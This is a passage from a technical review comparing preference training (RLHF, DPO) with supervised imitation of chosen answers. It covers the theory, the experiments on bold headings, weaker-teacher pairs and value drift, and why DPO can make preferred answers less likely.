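The likelihood in these theorems is that of the raters' choices, given the two answers they saw, whereas SFT maximises the likelihood of the chosen answers themselves. So the theorems show that reinforcement learning can be an indirect way of doing what DPO does, but they don't settle whether either method amounts to SFT on the chosen answers.

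Swamy and colleagues do prove one result about SFT. SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning, takes human-written examples as the chosen answers and the model's own samples as the rejected ones. In a version with a linear loss that draws fresh samples throughout training, its average update is identical to that of SFT. The rejected answers drop out because the model's probabilities always add up to one:

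Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest. Updates that lower the probability of samples from the current model, regardless of their quality, cancel out on average. With this linear loss, rejected answers can therefore change the average update only if they differ systematically from what the model usually produces, for instance because they lost a comparison. The logistic loss that DPO uses weights pairs unequally, so the updates no longer cancel exactly.

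In practice, reward models and policies need not form equivalent classes. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO when they don't. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the language model cannot represent the best policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. In the reverse case, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. If the reward model cannot represent the true reward and the language model cannot represent the best policy, either method can do better. Shi and colleagues saw the same pattern in small experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, in which they weakened the policy or the reward model by freezing some of its layers.

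### Why two-stage training did better on summaries

Swamy and colleagues tested their theory on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each policy and its reward model from the same SFT checkpoint on the same human preference pairs, which comes close to the conditions of the theorems. To avoid comparing two different optimisers, they used DPO for both methods. Offline DPO trained directly on the human pairs. Online DPO sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and the worst. (They sampled once, at the start, rather than continuously.)

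With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO clearly outperformed offline DPO, although the two would perform equally well if the theorems described practice. The difference in win rate stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points when the team varied the number of human pairs. A round of online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human judgements.

They considered several explanations before settling on one.

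| Proposed reason for the gap | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The model's own samples add information | A reward model fitted to the same human pairs ranks those samples, so they can't add information about human preferences |
| Offline DPO controls distance from the reference policy less well | Both methods used the same regulariser, and the gap remained |
| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Extra prompts nearly tripled the online training set but barely changed the win rate |
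| Reward models make better use of varied data | With pairs from the SFT model alone, a round of online DPO still improved the offline DPO model |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | They also did better on held-out pairs of the familiar kind, which this explanation leaves unexplained |

The favoured explanation is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A reward model only has to score a finished text, while a policy has to predict at every token which continuations will turn out well. If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions, the reward model will be more accurate than the policy. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, a much smaller set than all the policies DPO could produce. In support of this, reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of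 several summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy, and larger ones did no better.

Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the advantage would disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as generating. For two-word summaries, online DPO improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. It gave no improvement when the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a particular human-written summary. Both results fit the prediction, but both have other possible causes. Two-word summaries leave less room for improvement. Overlap with a reference summary is hard to predict without seeing that summary, so the reward model may have been poor.

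Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer a more direct challenge in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained Pythia-1B with the DPO loss to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but widely believed to be hard to find. On new networks, the trained model's log ratios ranked a correct route above an incorrect one 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a conventional reward model. Yet the trained model never generated a correct route, even for the networks it had trained on, so a policy can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to generate them.

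Razin and colleagues instead attribute the weakness of DPO's implicit rewards to their reliance on particular tokens. Raising one answer's log ratio may leave a paraphrase's log ratio unchanged or even lower it. In tests on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, implicit rewards did worse than conventional reward models on paraphrased or translated answers, but about as well or better when the subject changed to maths or code.

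This rules out the simplest version of the favoured explanation, in which DPO struggles because it has to produce good answers to recognise them, but it doesn't rule out a statistical version. Shi and colleagues show that a policy's token probabilities have to encode the expected value of every partial answer, which depends on both the reward and the reference policy. They construct a task where the true reward depends on only k of d features. With n preference pairs, the error of a reward model that exploits this shrinks like k log(d)/n, whereas DPO's error shrinks like d/n. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, the reward model was also more accurate when data were scarce. The token-level and statistical accounts are compatible, and both concern how well each method fits the raters' choices from limited data.

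### Copying the winners can at most double an answer's probability

The strongest evidence against treating RLHF as imitation of the chosen answers comes from calculating what such imitation would produce. Draw two answers independently from the base policy, here the model that generates the pairs, and let a rater pick one. Write w(y) for the average chance that answer y beats a random answer from the same model. Answer y can win by coming first and beating the second answer, which has probability π_base(y) × w(y). It can also win by coming second and beating the first, with the same probability. Therefore

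probability that the winner is y = 2 × π_base(y) × w(y)

An answer's win rate w(y) is at most 1, so a model that perfectly copies the winners can at most double that answer's probability. The log ratio of the new probability to the old one is log(2w(y)), which is at most about 0.69 and is negative for any answer that wins less than half the time. The log ratio has no lower limit, and an answer that almost always loses keeps almost none of its original probability.

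*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives the same target for SFT on preferred answers. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) derives the general case, in which people pick one of K candidates, as users of some image generators do. The probability of picking each candidate is proportional to the exponential of its reward, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two candidates. One round of training on the picked candidates then multiplies any candidate's probability by a factor of less than K.

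Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The base policy gives each answer half the time, and raters prefer A in 80% of comparisons between them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward exceeds B's by log 4, or about 1.39. The table compares the target distributions of different methods.

| Target | Probability of A | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 50% | 1 |
| Imitating the winners of pairs | 65% | 1.9 |
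| Imitating the winners of groups of four | 73.6% | 2.8 |
| Imitating the winners of very large groups | 80% | 4 |
| RLHF optimum, β = 1 | 80% | 4 |
| RLHF optimum, β = 0.1 | 99.9999% | about 1,050,000 |

Imitating the winners of pairs produces A 65% of the time instead of 80% because half of all pairs contain the same answer twice. Among those pairs, the winner is A 50% of the time, whatever raters think. Among pairs with different answers, the winner is A 80% of the time, so the overall average is 65%. SFT on the winners trains on both kinds of pair. With the Bradley-Terry loss, pairs of identical answers have no effect on training because their reward difference is always zero, so only pairs with different answers affect the result.

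The gap between 65% and 80% would remain even with unlimited data and computing power, because the targets themselves differ. The example already assumes unlimited data, exact optimisation and a model that can represent any distribution, and under those conditions the direction in which KL divergence is minimised makes no difference. Xiao and colleagues suggest, by contrast, that SFT and RLHF should in theory reach the same solution, and that they differ in practice because data and computation are limited and because the two methods minimise KL divergence in opposite directions.

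In this example, the two-answer replacement more than doubles the reward advantage that their imitation loss gives A, from log(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, to 1.39, which is the true Bradley-Terry difference. The replacement would be harmless if raters chose among very many candidates for each prompt instead of two. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, in this limit, one round of imitating the winners gives the RLHF optimum at β = 1, and t rounds give the optimum at β = 1/t, provided each round draws new candidates from the updated model. Ten rounds would therefore match β = 0.1.

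Repeated imitation also works with pairs, but more slowly. In the example, a second round on pairs from the updated model raises A to 79%, and a third raises it to 89%. Each round can at most double an answer's probability, so an answer that starts at one in a million needs at least 19 rounds to reach one half. Moving to the RLHF optimum at β = 0.1 can make the same change in a single step if the answer has a modest advantage in reward.

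When rewards differ only slightly, a single round of imitating the winners of pairs closely resembles weak RLHF. The sigmoid function is nearly a straight line around zero, with a slope of one quarter, so 2w(y) is approximately exp( (r(y) − average r)/2 ), which is the form of the RLHF optimum at β = 2. Even in the two-answer example, where the difference isn't small, RLHF at β = 2 gives 67% and imitation gives 65%. The two methods therefore usually push probabilities in the same direction, but only RLHF has an adjustable strength. For comparison, Swamy and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their DPO runs.

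Zhang and Ranganath calculate that a model that copies the winners beats the base policy with probability 0.5 + 2 × Var(w), where Var(w) is the variance of w across the base policy's answers, averaged over prompts. In the example this comes to 54.5%, against 59% for the RLHF optimum at β = 1 and about 65% at β = 0.1. If the base policy never repeated itself and raters agreed on a strict ranking of its answers, a model that copied the winners would beat it two thirds of the time. These figures describe ideal targets. In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, SFT came close to its predicted win rate, while RLHF fell well short.

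The limit of two applies only when both answers come from the base policy. If a stronger model or a person wrote the chosen answers, imitation can multiply their probability by any factor, because the base policy may almost never have produced them. So a large change in probability after training on such answers isn't by itself evidence that the training did something other than imitate.

### A training method built on the imitation view

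Xiao and colleagues turned their argument into a method called direct imitation learning (DIL). Its aim is to match the distribution of chosen answers without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. Write ρ(y) for an answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference policy, so that log ρ(y) is the log ratio. The default loss is

DIL loss = −ρ(chosen) + ½ ρ(rejected)²

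In its original form, the second term calls for samples from the reference policy. Xiao and colleagues use the rejected answers instead, because they want to make those less likely and because it works well in practice. In the two-answer example, this moves the minimum of the loss from a 65% probability for A, which is exactly A's share of the winning answers, to 80%, the same as for RLHF at β = 1. The match with RLHF is particular to this example, but the example shows that DIL as implemented need not copy the chosen answers either, because its loss also uses the information that rejected answers carry about what raters dislike.

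DIL compared well with DPO. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 49.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after DIL training, compared with 38.7% after DPO and 46.3% for the SFT model. DIL also reduced the probability of chosen answers less than DPO did. When summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DIL's output to the SFT model's 75% of the time, compared with 71% for DPO's output.

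The summary experiment is also evidence against copying. Xiao and colleagues made its reference model by training Pythia-2.8B on the chosen summaries, so the model had already been trained to imitate them before preference training began. If DPO and DIL only copied the distribution of chosen answers, they would have had little left to learn, and their summaries would have beaten the chosen ones about half the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the chosen ones 58% of the time and DIL's 60% of the time. On a dialogue dataset, the figures were 59% and 65%. Part of the margin over 50% may come from differences between GPT-4's preferences and the human raters', or from the way the models sampled their answers, so the experiment supports the calculation but does not prove it.

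### Fitting choices and copying answers

Preference training is imitation in the sense that it fits preference data by maximum likelihood. Minimizing either the Bradley-Terry loss or the DPO loss means finding the model that makes the raters' recorded choices most probable. In the two-answer example at β = 1, the trained model gives A exactly as often as raters prefer it. It has copied the raters' choices between two given answers. Under the conditions that Swamy and colleagues set out, a separate reward model and reinforcement learning do not improve this fit. Where they help in practice, it is probably because they fit the choices better from limited data.

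Preference training is not imitation if imitation means copying the distribution of chosen answers. That distribution depends on how often the base policy produced each answer and what raters thought of it, but not on β. In an extreme case, the Hamiltonian cycle experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a policy that ranked every training pair correctly but never produced an answer of the kind raters would have chosen.

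If an answer wins 80% of its comparisons with the base policy's other answers, a model that perfectly copies the winners would give it a log ratio of 0.47. Its log ratio at the RLHF optimum could be higher or lower, depending on β and the rewards of the other answers.

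## Do imitation and preference training give different results on the same data?

Imitation and preference training are easiest to tell apart when the chosen answers are worse than what the model already produces. Imitating such answers should make the model worse, but preference training could still improve it, because the model learns from the difference between chosen and rejected answers. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran several such experiments in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. In each one, both training runs start from the same checkpoint, called the base policy, which is usually a finished instruction-following model.

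### A test with bold headings

In the simplest experiment, Geng and colleagues counted bold section headings. When a prompt asks for bold sections, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct writes an average of 5.9 per answer. The researchers had the same model write answers with an exact number of headings, checked the counts with a program, and used 16,384 training examples. They then counted the headings each trained model wrote on new prompts.

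| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, chosen and rejected both with 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on three-heading answers moved the model's average towards three. DPO with three-heading chosen answers moved it away from three, to far more headings than any training answer had. The rejected answers account for the difference, because the average hardly changed when they had three headings too. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on the same training texts lowered the average to 1.1. A model that was copying its chosen answers would not have averaged far above three before the swap and 1.1 after it.

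SFT on answers with nine headings produced an average of 24.6 headings, whereas exact imitation would give nine. A minority of answers with very many headings could produce such an average. Overshoot alone is therefore not a sign of preference training, and the direction of the change is better evidence.

A simple model shows how training on pairs that differ by one heading can lead to answers that average 81. Suppose the only effect of DPO is to add a fixed amount λ to an answer's log ratio for each heading, apart from a normalising constant. If the preferred answer has three headings and the rejected one has two, the margin is λ. Raising λ always lowers the DPO loss, so the loss doesn't keep the number of headings near three. If the number of headings initially follows a Poisson distribution (a standard distribution for counts) with a mean of 5.9, training multiplies that mean by e^λ. A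 λ of 2.62 gives a mean of 81, and a λ of −1.7 gives 1.1. Pairs with equal counts leave λ at zero and the mean at 5.9.

Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of headings, so 81.1 counts as a success. But in the example they print, the trained model put nearly every word in bold, which someone who prefers three headings to two is unlikely to want. The pairs contained no information about longer lists of headings, but the network extended the trend. It could do the same with length, flattery or any other feature that separates chosen from rejected answers.

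### Training on answers from weaker models

To test general ability, Geng and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with scored answers from many models. They removed all answers from models rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. The best remaining model, Vicuna-33B, was rated 1091, compared with 1103 and 1176 for the two Llama models they trained. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks.

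| Model | Before training | SFT on chosen answers | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT lowered the 8B model's average by 7.8 points and DPO raised it by 0.6, so most of the gap between the methods is damage from SFT. That damage depends on the training settings as well as the answers, since SFT with a tiny learning rate would have left the average near 63.9. Ordinary imitation may also explain part of DPO's gain, because each chosen answer was the best of several weak ones, and some may have been better than what Llama would have written.

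Another experiment rules out that possibility by using the model's own answers as the chosen ones. For 50,000 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the chosen answers and a 3B model from the same family wrote the rejected ones. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the 8B model's average score from 63.9 to 62.7. These answers were greedy, meaning they took the most probable token at every step, so imitating them narrows the model's output. SFT on random samples from the model would have no effect on average. DPO raised the average score from 63.9 to 64.3, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

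A gain of 0.4 points is small, and such results can vary with the random seed. The comparison between the two label orders is more convincing. Both runs used the same texts, and the run trained to prefer the stronger model's answers did better on seven of the eight benchmarks.

Geng and colleagues then tested the idea on Tülu 3, an earlier full, open training recipe from the Allen Institute. In the original recipe, GPT-4o picks the chosen answers from a pool that includes models with 70 billion parameters or more. Geng and colleagues kept the recipe's SFT checkpoint, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and its prompts, but took every chosen answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected answer from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. DPO on these pairs raised the average score over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the official Tülu 3 model, which was trained on the original pairs. The Olmo 3 pairs use the same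 idea, with answers from a large Qwen model preferred to those from a small one.

Qwen 2.5 3B averages 57.5 on these benchmarks, about the same as the SFT checkpoint. But on MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen scores 63.1 and the checkpoint 31.2. The improvement on MATH to 42.6 after training may therefore be ordinary learning from better answers. Other gains are harder to explain that way. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions about the form of its answer, training raised the score from 71.3 to 78.6, although Qwen scores only 64.0. In a separate run, chosen answers from Llama-3.2-3B raised the GSM8K score from 76.0 to 81.5, although that Llama model scores only 75.7.

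Unwanted differences between the two sources can carry over too. Qwen 2.5 3B scores an average of 57.6 on resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 71.1 for the 1.5B model. After training on the Qwen pairs, the Tülu model's score fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suspect that the safety difference between the Qwen models caused the drop. That can only be part of the explanation, because training on the official Tülu 3 pairs also lowered the score, to 79.1.

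### How two poor teachers can improve a better student

Geng and colleagues also prove that learning from a difference can work in a much simpler setting, logistic regression. Here a model is a vector θ that sorts inputs into two classes by which side of a plane they fall on. A second vector, θ*, determines the true labels. The inputs follow a standard bell-curve distribution in every dimension, so a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between θ and θ*.

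Two teachers label each input, and training makes the student favour the better teacher's label (c) over the worse teacher's (r). When the teachers agree, the two parts of the update cancel. Averaged over all inputs, the update is proportional to

θ_c / ‖θ_c‖ − θ_r / ‖θ_r‖

Write α for the cosine of a model's angle with θ*, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that guesses. Measured along θ*, the update has length α_c − α_r. This is positive whenever teacher c is the better one, however poor both are. The rest of the update consists of the teachers' errors. With α₀ for the student, accuracy rises at first if

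(α_c − α_r) × (1 − α₀²) > α₀ × (overlap of the student's errors with the difference between the teachers' errors)

In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so the overlap is close to zero. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student when the space has more than 2,000 dimensions. SFT on the better teacher's labels would eventually lower the student's accuracy to 70%.

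However, the possible gain in this example is very small, and training has to stop early to obtain it. If all the errors are exactly perpendicular, the formula gives a peak accuracy of about 80.2%. Accuracy then falls towards 57%, below both teachers, because the accumulated difference between the teachers outweighs what the student started with. As with the headings, the pairs determine which way the student moves but not how far it should go. The theorem also relies on the errors being mostly unrelated, but language models trained on similar text may well share mistakes. If the chosen teacher shares more of the student's mistakes than the rejected one does, training can reinforce them.

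### How good do the chosen answers need to be?

Geng and colleagues tested what limits the effect by building 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and always labelling the larger model's answer as chosen. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. Performance after DPO rose with the average rating gap between chosen and rejected answers up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Chosen answers from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than the model being trained (Tülu-3-8B-SFT), helped less than expected from their rating gap. Once the chosen answers came from a model about as good as the one being trained, better answers added little.

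SFT, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from a stronger model, and the benefit grew with that model's strength. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model still beat SFT on answers from the 72B model. This comparison somewhat favours DPO, because Geng and colleagues report its results with whichever rejected answers worked best for each chosen model. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had also already been through SFT on strong answers, so further SFT had less to add.

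Two of the 21 datasets made the Tülu model worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72B model and the rejected answers from the next largest models (32B and 14B), and the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers both fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that such a fall may be particularly harmful when both answers are much better than the model's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

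Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, started from the same checkpoint and concluded that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. They used a reward model to sort five answers per prompt into tiers from best to worst, then varied either the chosen or the rejected answer while holding the other fixed. These are their UltraFeedback results on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark scored by a judge model with a correction for length.

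| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Raising the quality of the chosen answers from low to best added 10.7 points, while lowering the quality of the rejected ones from high to worst added 2.9. Better chosen answers also widen the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects. Better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed roughly constant, while widening the gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 when the chosen answers stayed constant.

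They also derive a formula for the exact optimum of the DPO loss when chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × ( π_w(y) / π_l(y) )^(1/β)

If the rejected answers come from the reference policy and β is 1, DPO's optimum is exactly the distribution of chosen answers, so DPO amounts to imitation. Pan and colleagues study a version of DPO that keeps the chosen answers fixed and draws new rejected answers from the current model. They prove that for a small β, its average update is nearly that of SFT with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In their UltraFeedback experiment, this version scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 for SFT on the same chosen answers.

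In the headings test, the formula's ratio is infinite for three headings and zero for two. It is undefined for most answers, because both distributions are zero for any other number of headings, so the result there depends on how the network generalises. Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO doesn't change the probability of an answer that never appears in the data. This can hold only if training can adjust each answer's probability separately. Real networks share parameters across answers, and the 81 headings are a clear counterexample.

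The experiments conflict less than the conclusions do. DPO doubled the AlpacaEval score even when low answers were paired with the worst ones, so it did not need excellent chosen answers to improve the model. Pan and colleagues rank each answer against other answers to the same prompt, not against the model's own, so their tiers do not show where the threshold that Geng and colleagues found would fall. The benchmarks also differ. When the chosen answers went from low to best, GSM8K rose by only 1.1 points and IFEval by 0.9, so an average over eleven benchmarks, most of them with definite right answers, would hide much of the effect that Pan and colleagues saw in chat. Most plausibly, better chosen answers make a model's answers look much better to a judge, while contrast can improve a model even when the chosen answers are no better than its own.

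Neither study had perfectly ordered pairs. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) scored five public preference datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, the reward model agreed with the chosen label for only 70 to 80% of pairs. Geng and colleagues found that their rule of preferring the larger model's answer matched GPT-4o's choice 80.5% of the time. A small average gap between chosen and rejected answers can therefore mean that the answers are similar or that many pairs are in the wrong order.

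### Graded and pass/fail tasks

An early comparison suggests that the kind of task matters too. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters either to imitate the better answer in each pair or to score it above the worse one. Scoring worked much better than imitation on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as judging summaries, but the two methods performed about equally well on pass/fail tasks, such as recognising code that passes its tests.

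Askell and colleagues give an intuitive reason. When quality comes in degrees, imitation has to either use only the few best examples or copy many mediocre ones. A comparison between two mediocre answers is still useful for learning to rank. On a pass/fail task, every passing example is suitable to copy.

This experiment tested only how well the models rank answers. The imitation model ranked them by their average log probability per token, while the ranking model produced a separate score. As the Hamiltonian cycle experiment showed, a model can rank answers well and still be unable to write good ones. The two kinds of task also weren't clearly separated, since Askell and colleagues counted HellaSwag as graded even though it is a multiple-choice test with one labelled answer per question. Their imitation models also had an advantage on code because they had already been trained on a lot of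 Python.

### Which stage changes a model's values?

If preference training follows the differences between chosen and rejected answers, it should have little effect on any feature they share. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested this with opinions. At many points in training, they asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on eleven topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

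SFT changed these stances quickly. Training the pretrained Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. In WildChat, 72% of the answers on the eleven topics are neutral, and many of those are refusals. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset whose answers mostly take a supportive stance, raised support for immigration by 15 points.

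Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on two standard preference datasets and report little further change. That description fits DPO better than the other methods, since DPO changed no stance by more than 13 points on the three topics in their main comparison. PPO raised support for climate action by 20 points, and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, raised it by 27. Both changes are larger than some of the changes from SFT.

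In most of the standard pairs, the chosen and rejected answers took nearly the same stance. Bhatia and colleagues therefore had another model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supporting answers were the chosen ones in DPO, the WildChat-trained Llama model's support for abortion rose by 84 points. When they reversed the labels, its opposition rose by 90 points. A model's values can change a great deal after SFT if the chosen and rejected answers express different values, so the finding that SFT sets values largely reflects what common preference datasets contain.

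The ranking of the algorithms is less certain. PPO moved the same Llama model's stances by at most 14 points on these pairs, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to its KL penalty. But they ran DPO at twenty times the learning rate they used for PPO and SimPO. For the Alpaca-trained Llama model, the paper reports that PPO raised opposition to immigration by 37 points and DPO by only 26. However, it prints identical changes for the Alpaca-trained Qwen model, so at least one set must be wrong. The experiment also did not test SFT on the supporting answers alone, which might have changed the model's opinions just as much.

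### What a clean comparison requires

Learning rates also complicate Geng and colleagues' comparison of DPO and SFT. In the headings test, they searched DPO learning rates from 0.0000001 to 0.0000007 and SFT rates from 0.000001 to 0.00005. They used batches of 32 for DPO and 256 for SFT, so one pass through 16,384 examples meant 512 updates for DPO but 64 for SFT. These differences affect how much a model changes, but they can't explain why reversing the labels reverses the direction of the change. They matter more for the benchmark averages, where the evidence is the size of a gain or loss.

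SFT might look harmful at its final checkpoint only because it has moved the model much further from the starting checkpoint than preference training has. Using the same learning rate for both methods would not solve this, because the two losses produce gradients of different sizes. A fairer comparison would test the two models at several equal distances from the starting checkpoint, measured for instance by KL divergence.

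The comparison also depends on whether the model has already been trained on the chosen answers. In the UltraFeedback experiment by Pan and colleagues, SFT on the best answers raised AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7 to 35.8, almost the 36.5 that DPO reached with the same chosen answers and the worst rejected ones. DPO from the same starting checkpoint could therefore gain a lot just by learning what the chosen answers look like. DPO led by more on other benchmarks, scoring 77.4 against 74.1 on IFEval and 62.2 against 57.1 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Separating the effects would require running SFT on the chosen answers until it stops helping, then comparing more SFT with preference training from that point. The summary experiment by Xiao and colleagues partly did this, since it began after SFT on the chosen summaries.

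SFT on chosen answers also benefits from the raters' judgements, because the raters picked those answers. Running SFT on one answer picked at random from each pair would show how much this selection helps. Anything preference training adds beyond SFT on the chosen answers comes from contrast with the rejected ones.

Some developers add an SFT term to the preference loss:

loss = DPO loss − c × log π(chosen)

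At the start of training, the DPO part pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down, each with weight β/2, or 0.05 when β is 0.1. If the SFT term's weight c is 1, the total weight on the chosen answer is 1.05, and about 95% of it comes from imitation. An improvement from this combined loss is weak evidence about the effect of preference training unless another run uses the SFT term alone. Geng and colleagues avoided this problem by using DPO without an SFT term. SimPO, which also had no SFT term, raised the Tülu model's average to 62.4, so the result does not depend on DPO's particular loss.

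The most informative data are pairs whose chosen answers are no better than the model's own, because imitating the chosen answers and learning from the contrast within each pair should then change the model in opposite directions. Pairs with the chosen and rejected answers swapped, and pairs whose answers are equally good, would serve as controls. Two models can reach the same benchmark score even if training made different answers more likely, so a full comparison would also include the log ratios of the chosen answers, the rejected answers and fresh samples from the starting checkpoint.

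## Why can the preferred answer become less likely during training?

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so training can lower the loss while making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log probability falls further. A fall in the chosen answer's probability is called likelihood displacement, and it is common. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on pairs of dialogue answers from Anthropic. The log probability of the chosen answers fell by an average of 11.9 and that of the rejected answers by 26.35, so the margin grew by 14.45. A fall of 11.9 makes an answer about 150,000 times less likely, but in an answer of 100 tokens, it lowers the probability of each token by an average of only about 11%.

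### What one DPO step does

Each DPO step moves the model's parameters in this direction:

c × [ ∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected) ], where c = β × σ( −β × margin )

The factor c starts at β/2 and shrinks as the margin grows. It multiplies both gradients equally, so it affects the size of the step but not the balance between the two answers. Write g_c for the chosen answer's gradient and g_r for the rejected one's. A small step then changes the log probability of the chosen answer in proportion to

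‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r

The first term, ‖g_c‖², comes from raising the chosen answer's probability. The second, −g_c · g_r, is a side effect of lowering the rejected answer's probability, and it lowers the chosen answer's probability too when the two gradients point in similar directions. The chosen answer becomes less likely if the overlap g_c · g_r is larger than ‖g_c‖². Since the overlap can't exceed the product of the two gradients' lengths, this requires the rejected answer's gradient to be longer than the chosen answer's.

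The preferred answer could never become less likely if the model stored an independent score for each answer. The softmax function would turn these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. A DPO step would raise the preferred answer's score, lower the rejected answer's score by the same amount, and leave the others unchanged. The preferred answer's probability would therefore increase, whatever the size of the step.

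The preferred answer can become less likely only if different answers share parameters, as they do in every language model. At each position, the network computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector with the hidden state. Changing the hidden state therefore changes the scores of all tokens at once.

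An example with three one-token answers and a two-dimensional hidden state shows the effect. The chosen answer is "No" and the rejected one is "Never". Each token's score also includes a fixed offset, which stands in for the many other dimensions of a real model. To widen the margin, training moves the hidden state in the direction (1, 0), which is the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector.

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Before | After | Log ratio |
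|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.45 | −0.64 |
| Never | (−2, 1) | −2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −1.64 |
| Yes | (2, 1) | +2 | 0.05 | 0.53 | +2.36 |

The margin rises from 0 to 1, and with β at 0.1 the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.64, but the model's most likely answer is now "Yes". If the scores had been independent, raising the score of "No" by 1 and lowering that of "Never" by 1 would have increased the probability of "No" to 0.96.

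"No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what they have in common. The remaining direction points away from "Never", and "Yes" lies further along it than "No" does. The lengths of the gradients also matter. Because the model already gives "No" 85% of the time, the gradient for "No" is only (−0.05, 0), while the one for "Never" is (−1.05, 0). Even a step a tenth as long lowers the probability of "No" slightly, to 84.3%, and it falls faster as "Yes" becomes more likely.

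The example keeps the token vectors fixed, but real training updates them too. Updating them acts like changing each token's score independently, which always makes the chosen token more likely. Displacement occurs when the update's effect through the hidden state lowers the chosen token's probability by more than the token-vector changes raise it.

### Experiments with one-word answers

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, produced the same effect in real models. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it. After a short round of SFT on one-word answers, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt with one pair of one-token answers. They repeated this for up to ten prompts per pair and discarded any run in which the loss ever rose, so unstable training can't explain the results. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred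 answer's probability during each run, averaged across runs.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | "yes", " Yes" | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | " No" | "Yes", " yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | " Yes", " yes" | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", " No" | "yes", "Yeah" |
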